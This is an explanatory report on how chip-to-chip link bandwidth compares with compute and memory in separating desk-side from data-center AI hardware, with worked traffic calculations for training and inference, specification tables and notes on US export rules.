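# Chip-to-chip interconnect bandwidth as the boundary between desk-side and data-center AI hardware

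## What are chip-to-chip links, and what is claimed about them?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the best known come from the US company NVIDIA. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and the interconnect is the set of links that carry data between them.

The fastest of these links exist almost only in data centers. A desk-side machine is a workstation or compact computer that serves one person or a small team and runs from an ordinary power supply. Its chip can have much of the computing speed of a data-center chip, but the machine usually lacks the fast links. Some researchers and officials have concluded that the links, more than the speed or memory of any single chip, separate machines that can train large models from powerful workstations. Governments care about this because a rule on AI hardware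 needs to restrict training clusters without restricting everyone's workstation.

### Three properties of a chip

People mostly compare AI hardware on computing speed, memory and interconnect. Computing speed is usually measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. Memory varies in capacity (how much data the chip can hold) and bandwidth (how fast the chip can read and write it). Data-center AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* defines interconnect bandwidth as the maximum rate of data transfer between chips. If it is too low, chips sit idle during training until data arrives.

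NVIDIA's A100, a data-center chip from 2020, shows how much these numbers differ. NVIDIA lists the larger-memory version at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with 80 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 2,000 GB/s. The chip's fastest links to other GPUs carry 600 GB/s, and its connection to the rest of an ordinary computer carries 64 GB/s. The GPU links therefore have less than a third of the memory's bandwidth, and the connection to the rest of the computer has about a thirtieth.

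### Scale-up links and scale-out networks

That ordinary connection is PCIe, the standard bus that expansion cards use to exchange data. GPUs could already communicate over PCIe, but it became a bottleneck as data sets grew. According to the hardware encyclopedia WikiChip, NVIDIA designed its NVLink connection to take GPU-to-GPU traffic off the bus. The first version had five times the bandwidth of PCIe. According to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), NVLink made it practical to split single layers of a model across several GPUs. NVIDIA also offered NVLink on some gaming cards, most recently the RTX 3090, but its newer gaming cards have only PCIe.

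The following GPU generation added NVSwitch, a switching chip that, according to NVIDIA, lets every GPU in a server exchange data with every other. For years the typical group was eight GPUs in one server. In newer systems such as the GB200 NVL72, 72 GPUs in a rack share one set of NVLink connections.

NVLink is a scale-up link, a very fast link that lets a group of chips work almost as one. Chips joined by such links form a scale-up domain. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) lists AMD's Helios, Google's TPU Pod and Amazon's Trn2 UltraServers as scale-up domains alongside NVIDIA's racks. Huawei has announced a domain of up to 384 chips with optical links.

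Outside the domain, data travels over the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster. The network is usually InfiniBand, a standard common in supercomputers, or a fast form of Ethernet, the standard used in most office networks. Scale-out networks can connect thousands of chips or more, but they are slower than the links inside the domain. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) gives a speed of 100 GB/s per port for current high-end network adapters, and several chips may have to share one port. Data also passes through several stages of switches, where congestion makes delays longer and harder to predict.

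The edge of the NVLink domain matters in practice to people who train models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training an open model on racks of 72 GPUs each. The team's software could scatter a tightly connected group of GPUs over several racks without warning, and the group's traffic then fell back from NVLink to InfiniBand. The team fixed this by having the software read an identifier shared by all GPUs in a rack and keep each group inside one rack.

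The definition of scale-up is not fully settled. Xu and colleagues count a set of links as scale-up if it joins enough chips for a given job, with the bandwidth and short delays that the job needs. They don't set a fixed number of chips or link rate. This definition is sensible for engineers but would be awkward in a law, because what qualifies changes whenever the models change.

### Bits, bytes and directions

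Many comparisons of links are wrong because they mix units. Makers usually quote scale-up links in gigabytes per second (GB/s, with a capital B) and network equipment in gigabits per second (Gb/s or Gbps). A byte is eight bits, so a reader has to divide the network figure by eight before comparing the two.

Bandwidth figures are also confusing because a link can send and receive at the same time. NVIDIA quotes NVLink's bidirectional bandwidth, which is data sent plus data received per second. On a symmetric link, that is twice the rate in one direction.

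The A100 makes a good worked example. According to slides on the website of the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a US government supercomputing center, each pair of signal wires carries 50 Gb/s, and the chip has 12 links that each carry 25 GB/s in and 25 GB/s out. (Four pairs at 50 Gb/s make 200 Gb/s, which is 25 GB/s.) The rest is multiplication:

| A100 NVLink | Gigabytes per second | Gigabits per second |
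|---|---|---|
| One link, one direction | 25 | 200 |
| All 12 links, one direction | 300 | 2,400 |
| All 12 links, both directions | 600 | 4,800 |

All of these figures are correct, and the largest is 24 times the smallest in the same unit. The advertised figure for the later H100 can also be misread. Lockwood points out, in notes on successive NVLink generations, that its 900 GB/s is 450 GB/s in each direction.

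A single comparison can confuse both bits with bytes and one-way with two-way bandwidth. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of NVIDIA B300 GPUs, grouped into scale-up domains of eight, in which each GPU has its own 800 Gb/s InfiniBand connection. NVIDIA lists that generation of NVLink at 1,800 GB/s per GPU, counting both directions. Comparing 1,800 with 800 makes NVLink look a little over twice as fast. In one direction, NVLink runs at 900 GB/s and InfiniBand at 100 GB/s, so NVLink is nine times as fast.

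Even NVIDIA's article on the third generation of NVSwitch confuses gigabits with gigabytes. It lists a "400 GB" network card for each of the eight GPUs in a server and a total of 800 GB/s in both directions, which is only correct if each card runs at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second each way. Bandwidth figures can also be totals for a whole rack. The 260 TB/s that NVIDIA advertises for its Vera Rubin rack is 3.6 TB/s per GPU, bidirectional, times 72 GPUs.

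How link bandwidth is counted can decide legal questions. The 2022 US export rule set its link threshold at an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 GB/s, as worded in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), and excluded traffic to the chip's working memory. The A100 meets that threshold exactly, but it would have reached only half of it if the rule had counted one direction.

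### A similar name for a different link

NVIDIA also makes a link called NVLink-C2C, for "chip-to-chip". In AI machines, it usually joins a GPU to a central processor (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system. It does not join a group of AI chips to one another, as NVLink does, but the two are easy to confuse on a specification sheet. Where NVIDIA pairs its Grace CPU with an H100, Lockwood gives NVLink-C2C a total of 900 GB/s across both directions, the same as the H100's NVLink connections to other GPUs.

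Some desk-side machines have NVLink-C2C, including NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a compact desktop computer. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review The GB10 Machine is so Freaking Cool* describes its central package as a 20-core CPU and one GPU connected by NVLink-C2C. NVIDIA advertises five times the bandwidth of PCIe for this link in *Accelerated Computing, Networking Drive Supercomputing in Age of AI*. That bandwidth helps the GPU exchange data with the CPU, but it doesn't affect how fast AI chips exchange data with each other, because the machine contains only one. Two Sparks can be combined over a network at 200 Gb/s, according to NVIDIA. That is 25 GB/s each way, the same as one of the A100's 12 links.

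### Why one model needs many chips

A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have too many to fit on one chip. Xu and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs at least 13 H100 chips to hold its parameters when it runs and 102 to hold what training keeps in memory. Finishing training within 60 days would take about 18,500, and Meta reported using more than 16,000.

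Engineers divide the work among the chips in four main ways, usually several at once:

- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different data. During training the copies have to share their updates. They do this with an all-reduce, an operation in which every chip contributes numbers and every chip receives their sum.
- In pipeline parallelism, successive layers of the model sit on different chips, which pass results along in sequence. Only neighbors exchange data, though a chip cannot start on a batch before the results from the previous chip arrive.
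- In tensor parallelism, several chips split each layer between them and must exchange results several times per layer. The calculation stops until each exchange finishes.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialist sub-networks and use only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). The specialists sit on different chips, and each token travels to the few it needs and back. The traffic is uneven, because the choice of specialists changes from token to token.

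Tensor and expert parallelism put the heaviest demands on links. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping both inside the scale-up domain whenever possible, while copies of the model in different domains can share updates over the scale-out network. Models can be trained without following this recommendation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with expert groups that each spanned eight servers, and without tensor parallelism. Slow links leave engineers with fewer good ways to divide a model, and the argument about hardware is over how much of a disadvantage that is.

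### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that link speed alone separates desk-side from data-center AI hardware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking whether developers follow rules on AI training, comes close to this. It describes much higher bandwidth between chips as the main difference between data-center and consumer chips, and compares 900 GB/s for the H100 with 64 GB/s for the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Both figures are bidirectional, and the first is about 14 times the second. Aarne and Petrie (2025) indirectly support the claim in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They judged that NVIDIA's leading gaming GPUs were not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-center GPUs, and arguably more cost-effective. If computing speed does not separate the two, link speed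 is an obvious candidate.

Other differences could also separate desk-side from data-center hardware. The *Chinchilla* proposal adds that data-center chips generally use less energy for the same work, and that license terms often keep consumer chips out of data centers. Memory could matter too. A desk-side machine with fast links between many AI chips, or a leading model trained on chips with slow links, would count against the strong version of the claim.

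The middle version treats link speed as one of several necessary tests, so a chip matters for large-scale training only if it is both fast and well connected. The 2022 export rule took this form. Kendler (2022), speaking for the US Commerce Department in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained that the rule covered only chips that exceeded a very high performance threshold and could also send information to other chips very quickly. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the department removed the link test a year later. NVIDIA makes a similar commercial argument, that peak FLOPS "are no longer enough", but it sells the links and so has an interest in saying so.

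The weakest version of the claim is that link speed changes only the cost and duration of training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that no basic fact rules out training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, and that the loss of performance may not deter a motivated actor, though it called massively decentralized training infeasible at the time. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the policy institute IAPS, forecast that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025. It attributed the gap mainly to the consumer chips' lower computing speed and memory bandwidth and did not mention links among the main causes, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim. Even the *Chinchilla* proposal allows that training over slow links may be possible with substantial penalties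 in cost and speed, so its remark about the main difference is better read as a description of practice in 2023 than as a physical limit.

Much of the disagreement is about how much cost or time slow links add. A government that badly wants a model can pay three times as much or wait three times as long. If slow links multiplied the cost a hundredfold, "only cost" would amount to a barrier, and the middle version would be right for most practical purposes. Real machines, chips that NVIDIA sold with deliberately slower links, and training runs over ordinary networks provide evidence on all three versions.

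## How much data must chips exchange to train and run a model?

A chip that can send data while it computes loses no time to a slow link as long as sending takes less time than computing. If it has to wait for each exchange, it loses the full time of the exchange.

### What an all-reduce costs

Training processes text in batches. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token. In the backward pass, the software computes gradients, which it uses to adjust each parameter. All-reduces sum gradients across copies of a model and partial results across chips that share a layer.

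A common method arranges n chips in a ring. Each chip cuts its data into n equal pieces. In every step it sends one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to that piece. After n − 1 steps, each chip holds one piece of the finished sum. The chips then pass the finished pieces around the ring for another n − 1 steps, until all of them have everything. Each chip has now sent 2(n − 1) pieces, and a piece is 1/n of the data, so:

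data sent per chip = 2(n − 1)/n × size of the data

The factor is 1.75 with 8 chips and 1.98 with 128, and it never reaches 2. Adding chips therefore hardly changes how much each one sends, though it adds steps, which increase delay. *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes code from NVIDIA's test program for GPU communication that uses the same factor.

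Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that rearranging the ring cannot reduce the amount of data chips must exchange. When n chips each hold one number to be summed, at least n − 1 messages must be sent before any chip can have the total. Each of the other n − 1 chips then needs at least one more message. However, a network whose switches do the adding can cut the traffic roughly in half. NVIDIA builds this function into its NVLink switches.

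### One model on eight chips

This example uses a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers. Its hidden width is 8,192, so 8,192 numbers represent each token as it moves from layer to layer. At 16 bits per number, each token takes up 16,384 bytes, or about 16 KB. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across eight chips. Each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers.

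Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 420 billion operations per token. If eight chips split the work evenly, each chip does 52.5 billion operations in 0.131 ms.

The traffic formula comes from *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), which describes NVIDIA's training software. Each layer needs four all-reduces, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For one token, an all-reduce covers 16,384 bytes, and each chip sends 1.75 times that, or 28,672 bytes. With four all-reduces in each of 80 layers, each chip sends 9.18 MB per token.

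The table shows how long 9.18 MB takes to cross different links. All rates are for one direction. The PCIe 5.0 rate is from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and the last column assumes that chips never compute while they communicate.

| Link | Rate, one way | Time to send | Compared with 0.131 ms of computing | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.020 ms | 16% | 87% |
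| A link at 200 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 0.046 ms | 35% | 74% |
| PCIe 5.0 | 64 GB/s | 0.143 ms | 109% | 48% |
| A 200 Gb/s network | 25 GB/s | 0.367 ms | 280% | 26% |

Sending and computing take equally long at about 70 GB/s, just above the rate of PCIe 5.0. Many cards send data more slowly. The RTX 4090's 64 GB/s counts both directions, so it can send only 32 GB/s and would need 0.29 ms to send the data.

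If the chips cannot overlap any of this traffic with computation, the same training takes 1.8 times as long over PCIe 5.0 as over NVLink, and 3.3 times as long over the 200 Gb/s network. These slowdowns are large, but far less than a hundredfold. They also occur only if engineers use tensor parallelism over a slow link, which they would normally avoid.

### Which traffic can chips hide?

Tensor-parallel communication is hard to overlap with computation, because the next calculation needs its result. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter in Google DeepMind researchers' online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, marks nearly all tensor-parallel exchanges as on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the total time. Summing gradients in data parallelism is not on that path, because a chip can send one layer's gradients while it computes those of the layer before.

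Software can still hide some tensor-parallel traffic, for instance by splitting a large calculation into parts and sending one part's result while computing another. *Ladder-Residual* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the model, rewiring the layers so that each one starts from a slightly outdated input and doesn't have to wait for the latest all-reduce. This made training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s 5–7% faster. The rewired model was nearly as good as the ordinary design at 1.2 billion parameters but somewhat worse at 3.5 billion. The small speedup suggests that waiting for traffic between chips slowed training only modestly on machines that had NVLink.

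### Joining 128 groups

The eight chips would need decades to train a model of this size on as much text as modern models use, so suppose that 128 such groups, 1,024 chips in all, share the work by data parallelism. Each group gets about 32,800 of the 4.2 million tokens in a batch. At 0.131 ms per token, a group computes for about 4.3 seconds per step.

At the end of a step, the groups add up their gradients. Each chip holds an eighth of the model, or 8.75 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 17.5 GB at 16 bits each. In this all-reduce over 128 groups, each chip sends 1.98 times that amount, about 35 GB. If each chip has its own 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network connection, this takes 0.7 seconds. The backward pass lasts about 2.9 seconds, so most or all of the transfer can happen during it.

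At 1 Gb/s per chip, an ordinary office network speed, the same exchange takes about 280 seconds, 65 times as long as the computing. Training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B, would take these chips about 178 days of computing alone. With a 280-second exchange after every batch, it would take more than 31 years. This delay is a barrier to summing all gradients at every step, which explains the interest in methods that synchronize rarely.

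Over a whole training step, each chip sends about 300 GB for tensor parallelism and 35 GB for data parallelism. The tensor-parallel traffic is also harder to overlap with computation, so it belongs on scale-up links, while the scale-out network can carry the rest.

Communication takes longer when several chips share a network card. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) tested machines, including some with GeForce gaming cards, in which all GPUs compete for the capacity of a single network card. If each group of eight chips in the example shared one 400 Gb/s card, each chip would get 6.25 GB/s and need 5.6 seconds to exchange its data, longer than the entire computation.

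### What the example leaves out

The example simplifies several things:

- It ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.
- It assumes that the chips store all intermediate results. Many training runs discard some and recompute them to save memory. According to *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024), this raises the number of all-reduces per layer from four to six, or 13.8 MB per token in the example. Computing also grows by a third, so the balance between the two shifts only slightly.
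- It keeps gradients at 16 bits. Zhang and colleagues summed theirs at 32 bits for stability, which would double the 35 GB.
- Links run at their rated speed and fixed delays are zero. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* warns that hardware specifications are not achieved bandwidth.
- Memory is sufficient. With the textbook's figure of 10 bytes per parameter for a common training method, each chip would need 87.5 GB before storing any intermediate results, more than the 80 GB of the larger A100. Groups can divide the extra training data among themselves instead of each keeping a full set. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a way to do this in the middle of the all-reduce, with no added traffic.

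Most of these make slow links look better than they are, although in-network adding and clever scheduling have the opposite effect. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute times.

### Dividing the model differently

Pipeline parallelism requires chips to exchange far less data. If the eight chips each take ten successive layers instead of an eighth of every layer, a chip in the middle sends 16 KB per token to the next chip in the forward pass and 16 KB to the previous one in the backward pass. The total of 33 KB is 280 times less than the 9.18 MB for tensor parallelism. Even a 10 Gb/s network carries it in 0.026 ms, while the computing takes 0.131 ms.

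In a pipeline, the last chip is idle until the first results reach it, and the first chip is idle at the end. To reduce this idle time, engineers split the batch into m smaller parts, called microbatches, and send them through one after another. With p stages, each chip is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(m + p − 1) of the time. For eight stages, that is 47% with eight microbatches but only 10% with 64. Newer schedules can remove the idle time almost entirely by saving some of the backward work for the gaps. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, one schedule from 2024 does this with at least 2p − 1 microbatches, but it uses more memory.

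Narayanan and colleagues likewise use tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers. They trained a trillion-parameter model this way on 3,072 A100s, at 52% of the chips' theoretical peak. Combining the two methods poorly cut speed by up to half, even with a fast network between servers. The harm from a slow link therefore depends on which traffic has to cross it.

Expert parallelism requires heavy traffic between chips. If each token in a model with the example's width and number of layers goes to eight experts on other chips, each layer must send eight 16 KB copies and receive eight results, then do the same in the backward pass. Over 80 layers, this totals 42 MB per token across all chips, compared with 73 MB for tensor parallelism in the dense example. But a mixture-of-experts model does less computation per token, so there is less computation to overlap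 with the traffic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model at 250 billion operations per token in training, against 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek overlaps much of the expert traffic with computation by working on two microbatches at once, computing one while transferring data for the other.

### Larger batches and faster chips

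The formulas reduce to two ratios that show what helps. For tensor parallelism, the time to send divided by the time to compute is:

(8/3) × L × h × (t − 1) × C / (N × W)

Here L is the number of layers, h the hidden width, t the number of chips in the group, N the number of parameters, C the operations per second of each chip and W the one-way link rate in bytes per second. For data parallelism with many groups, the ratio is approximately:

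(2/3) × C / (T × W)

T is the number of tokens each group handles per step. Model size cancels out because a larger model increases the computation and the amount of gradient data by the same factor.

T appears only in the second ratio, so doubling the batch halves the communication needed to sum gradients, relative to computation, but leaves the ratio for tensor parallelism unchanged. Wider layers lower the relative communication for tensor parallelism, because N grows with the square of h when the number of layers stays the same. How To Scale Your Model reaches the same conclusion for Google's TPU chips and finds that communication usually becomes the limit on tensor parallelism at between 8 and 16 chips.

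Beyond a point called the critical batch size, adding text to a batch improves each update only slightly and wastes most of the extra computing. If the batch size stays fixed, adding chips leaves each one with fewer tokens to process. Narayanan and colleagues measured the effect on a 175-billion-parameter model with a batch of 1,536 text sequences, first using a form of data parallelism that also spreads the parameters over all chips. When they went from 384 to 1,536 GPUs, speed per GPU fell from 144 to 44 trillion operations per second, and the estimated training time fell only from 90 to 74 days. With tensor and pipeline parallelism, the same 1,536 GPUs each ran at 141 trillion operations per second, and the estimated training time dropped to 23 days.

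Faster chips make the problem worse, because C is in the numerator of both ratios. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) compares the A100 with the B200 of 2024. Computing speed at 16 bits rose 7.2 times and memory bandwidth 5.1 times, but NVLink only tripled and the links between servers only doubled. *Mixture-of-Kittens* expects the trend to continue with the Vera Rubin generation, which it gives 3.5 times the 8-bit computing speed of the GB300 but 1.67 times the scale-up bandwidth. (NVIDIA's own figure is a doubling of NVLink, which still leaves links behind.)

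*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,048 trillion operations per second per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 systems, with tokens deliberately spread evenly over the experts. At that speed, a chip in the 70-billion-parameter example would compute for 0.050 ms per token. Exchanging the data would take 0.010 ms over NVLink at 900 GB/s one way, or 20% of the computing time. Over PCIe 5.0 it would still take 0.143 ms, almost three times the computing time, whereas the slower chip's PCIe and computing times were nearly equal. An old bus therefore limits a card more with each faster generation of processors, at least in this kind of work.

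### How large can a training run get?

In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, working with the research group Epoch AI, studied how large a training run could become before moving data limited it. They wrote a simulator that tries every way of dividing a model across a cluster and picks the fastest. For a three-month run on H100s, with NVLink inside servers of eight and InfiniBand between them, the chips' efficiency began to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time.

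They then assumed that NVLink could connect any number of H100s, which raised the limit for dense models twentyfold, to 4 × 10²⁹ operations. Fast links everywhere would therefore have helped only someone planning a run far larger than any before. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

A second limit, near 10³¹ operations, came from delay. Layers must run in order, and so must updates, so a training run has a minimum duration no matter how many chips share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that each matrix multiplication, with its communication, takes 9 microseconds, and that each update requires four of them in sequence per layer. The 70-billion-parameter example would need about 334,000 updates if trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used. At 2.9 ms each, the updates would take at least 16 minutes. Delay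 is no obstacle at this size, but it matters for enormous models because they need more layers and many more updates.

These limits are very uncertain, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge. They depend on how fast the critical batch size grows with the size of a run. A more optimistic formula from DeepSeek raised the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³. The simulator also did not account for chip failures, and it sent each token to only one expert, though current models use several. It assumed servers with NVLink, so its results don't cover clusters of gaming cards.

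*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) compared different sizes of scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by fast links, for a 480-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per batch. Larger domains made little difference with about 8,000 GPUs but helped more as the cluster grew, because each GPU then had fewer tokens and the best plan required more tensor parallelism. A wide scale-up domain therefore mostly benefits the very largest clusters, at least for dense models.

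*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports a measured result for mixture-of-experts models. Keeping each expert group inside one rack, so that its traffic stayed on NVLink instead of detouring over InfiniBand, made the whole training job 20% faster. This gain is much smaller than the difference in speed between the two links because expert traffic is only part of a training job. The InfiniBand connection was also a very good data-center network, far faster than any network in an office.

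### Running a model for one user

Running a trained model requires only forward passes and no gradients. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read all the parameters that the token uses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 140 GB.

An H100 reads its memory at 3,350 GB/s, so eight of them, each reading an eighth of the model, finish in 5.2 ms. The computing takes 0.044 ms. Tensor parallelism sends 4.6 MB per chip, which takes 0.010 ms over NVLink and 0.072 ms over PCIe 5.0. Reading memory takes most of the time, so judging by bytes alone, the choice of link would hardly matter.

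Delay matters more, because each token requires 160 all-reduces, one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say an all-reduce over NVLink typically takes about 10 microseconds in an eight-GPU server. At that speed, the 160 all-reduces take 1.6 ms, about a quarter of the total time per token.

Zhang and colleagues measured a similar share on eight H100s with a model of this size. With all communication removed, the model produced 43% more tokens per second for a single request, so communication normally took up about 30% of the time. When they switched off direct transfers between the GPUs to imitate a slow interconnect, that share rose to just over half. The two results imply that the model ran about a third slower without direct transfers, though it stayed usable. The test only approximates a machine without NVLink, because the hardware was otherwise the same.

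The difference can be even smaller on workstation cards. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) describes a machine with four RTX A5000 cards, joined in pairs by NVLink. When the experimenters moved two running instances of a model from NVLink to PCIe, throughput changed by about 2%. Each NVLink bridge joins only two cards, so the experiment could not show whether a fast link among all four would have helped more.

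Pipeline parallelism avoids the heavy traffic here too. Only 16 KB per token passes from one chip to the next, which takes 0.13 ms even at 1 Gb/s. But the chips take turns, so with a single user, seven of eight H100s would be idle at any moment, and reading the model would take 42 ms per token instead of 5.2 ms. That is about 24 tokens per second, still faster than most people read. Fast links let one user draw on the memory bandwidth of all the chips at once, but a large model can be split across several machines without them.

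Mixture-of-experts models are even easier to run this way, because each token uses only some of the parameters. Zhao and colleagues report nearly 20 tokens per second for the full DeepSeek-V3 on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a single consumer GPU, and therefore no GPU-to-GPU link.

### Serving many users

A company that serves thousands of users groups requests into batches so that the chips read each parameter once for many tokens. For a large mixture-of-experts model, it also uses expert parallelism, which spreads the experts across chips, so tokens have to travel between them.

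Zhao and colleagues estimated the best possible speed for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert per chip and 32 tokens on each chip at a time. In every layer, each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 one-byte numbers, and the results return as two-byte numbers:

(1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers = 6.05 MB

At 50 GB/s this takes 121 microseconds. Doubling that, because two microbatches take turns, and multiplying by 61 layers gives an estimated 14.8 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. At the 900 GB/s of a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives 0.82 ms and about 1,200 tokens per second.

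The eighteenfold difference is just the ratio of the two link speeds. The estimate assumes that computing never takes longer than communication, which favors the faster link, and Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody had tested the higher figure. NVIDIA, which sells NVLink, claims a much smaller advantage over the best standard Ethernet, up to 2.3 times the throughput in generating tokens. Its figure includes one simulated model and measures total output instead of speed per user.

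*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) measured the benefit of a wider domain by spreading the experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash over 8 and then 64 GPUs in one 72-GPU rack. With 64, each GPU held six experts instead of 48 and had fewer parameters to read. At 128 tokens per GPU, the time for one expert layer fell 43%, from 182 to 103 microseconds. The gain was small at one token per GPU, because each GPU used about the same number of experts in either arrangement. It was also small for very large batches, because computation took most of the time.

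The exchange barely slowed as the group grew. At one token per GPU, a round trip took between 16.6 and 17.8 microseconds at every size from 8 to 64 GPUs. A scale-out network between the servers would probably have reduced the gain, but the experiment did not test this because it ran entirely inside the rack.

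## How do desk-side and data-center machines compare on compute, memory and links?

AI hardware makers advertise figures that measure different things, so comparing machines requires converting the figures first. NVIDIA advertises up to 20 petaFLOPS, or 20,000 trillion operations per second, for its DGX Station, a workstation that went on sale in 2026. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. At 16 bits, the same datasheet lists 5 petaFLOPS with sparsity, which means 2.5 without it. Large models mostly train without sparsity, so dense (non-sparse) 16-bit speed is a fairer measure.

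The listed speed of a gaming card also depends on how precisely it adds. AI chips multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products, keeping the running total at 16 bits or, for more accuracy, 32. NVIDIA lists its GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card at 419 trillion operations per second with 16-bit totals but only 209.5 trillion with 32-bit totals. The lower figure should be used for comparison with data-center chips, because their usual figures are for 32-bit totals.

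### Specifications in late 2026

The link figures below count both directions.

| Machine | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory per chip (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link per chip (GB/s) | Chips joined at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Desk-side** | | | | | |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 210 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 (PCIe 5.0) | Cards in one computer |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | About 500 | 96 | 1,792 | 128 (PCIe 5.0) | Cards in one computer |
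| DGX Spark | About 125 | 128 | 273 | 50 (network) | 2 |
| DGX Station | 2,500 | 252 | 7,100 | 200 (network) | 2 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | Not published | Up to 512 | 1,200 | 20 per port, 6 ports | 4 in Apple's test |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | About 60 | Up to 128 | 256 | 10 per port, 2 ports | No fixed group |
| **Data-center** | | | | | |
| H100 server | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 (NVLink) | 8 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 2,500 | 278 | 8,000 | 1,800 (NVLink) | 72 |
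| Vera Rubin NVL72 | – | – | – | 3,600 (NVLink) | 72 |

Some of these entries need explaining:

- The RTX PRO 6000 is a card for professional workstations. NVIDIA gives only a headline speed of 4,000 trillion operations per second, which is for sparse 4-bit numbers. Dividing by eight gives 500 for dense 16-bit numbers, close to the 503.8 in HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Specs*. PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition*, the datasheet of a company that sells the card, lists PCIe 5.0 among the key features and no NVLink.
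- The DGX Spark's speed comes from the same division, starting from the 1 petaFLOP that NVIDIA advertises.
- Apple's *Mac Studio* specification gives up to 120 Gb/s for each Thunderbolt 5 port. A port reaches that rate by borrowing capacity from the other direction. Split evenly, it carries 80 Gb/s each way, or 20 GB/s in total. Apple (2026) reports that a cluster of four Mac Studios runs models up to three times as fast as one.
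- The AMD row describes a 2025 chip that several makers build into compact desktops. Its CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, as Apple's do.
- The memory figures for the GB300 rack are NVIDIA's totals of 20 TB and 576 TB/s divided by 72.
- Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300, is in the table for its links. NVIDIA still marks those specifications as preliminary.

All the speeds are theoretical peaks. NVIDIA calculates them at a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). This affects desk-side and data-center chips alike, so it matters less for ratios between their speeds.

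### Where the gap is widest

The following ratios are the figures for one GB300 chip in a rack divided by those for each desk-side chip. Where the Mac Studio and the AMD machine have a range, the low end is with all ports in use and the high end is with only one.

| GB300 chip compared with | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 12 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 14 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 5 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 14 |
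| DGX Spark | 20 | 2.2 | 29 | 36 |
| DGX Station | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | – | 0.5 | 6.7 | 15–90 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 42 | 2.2 | 31 | 90–180 |

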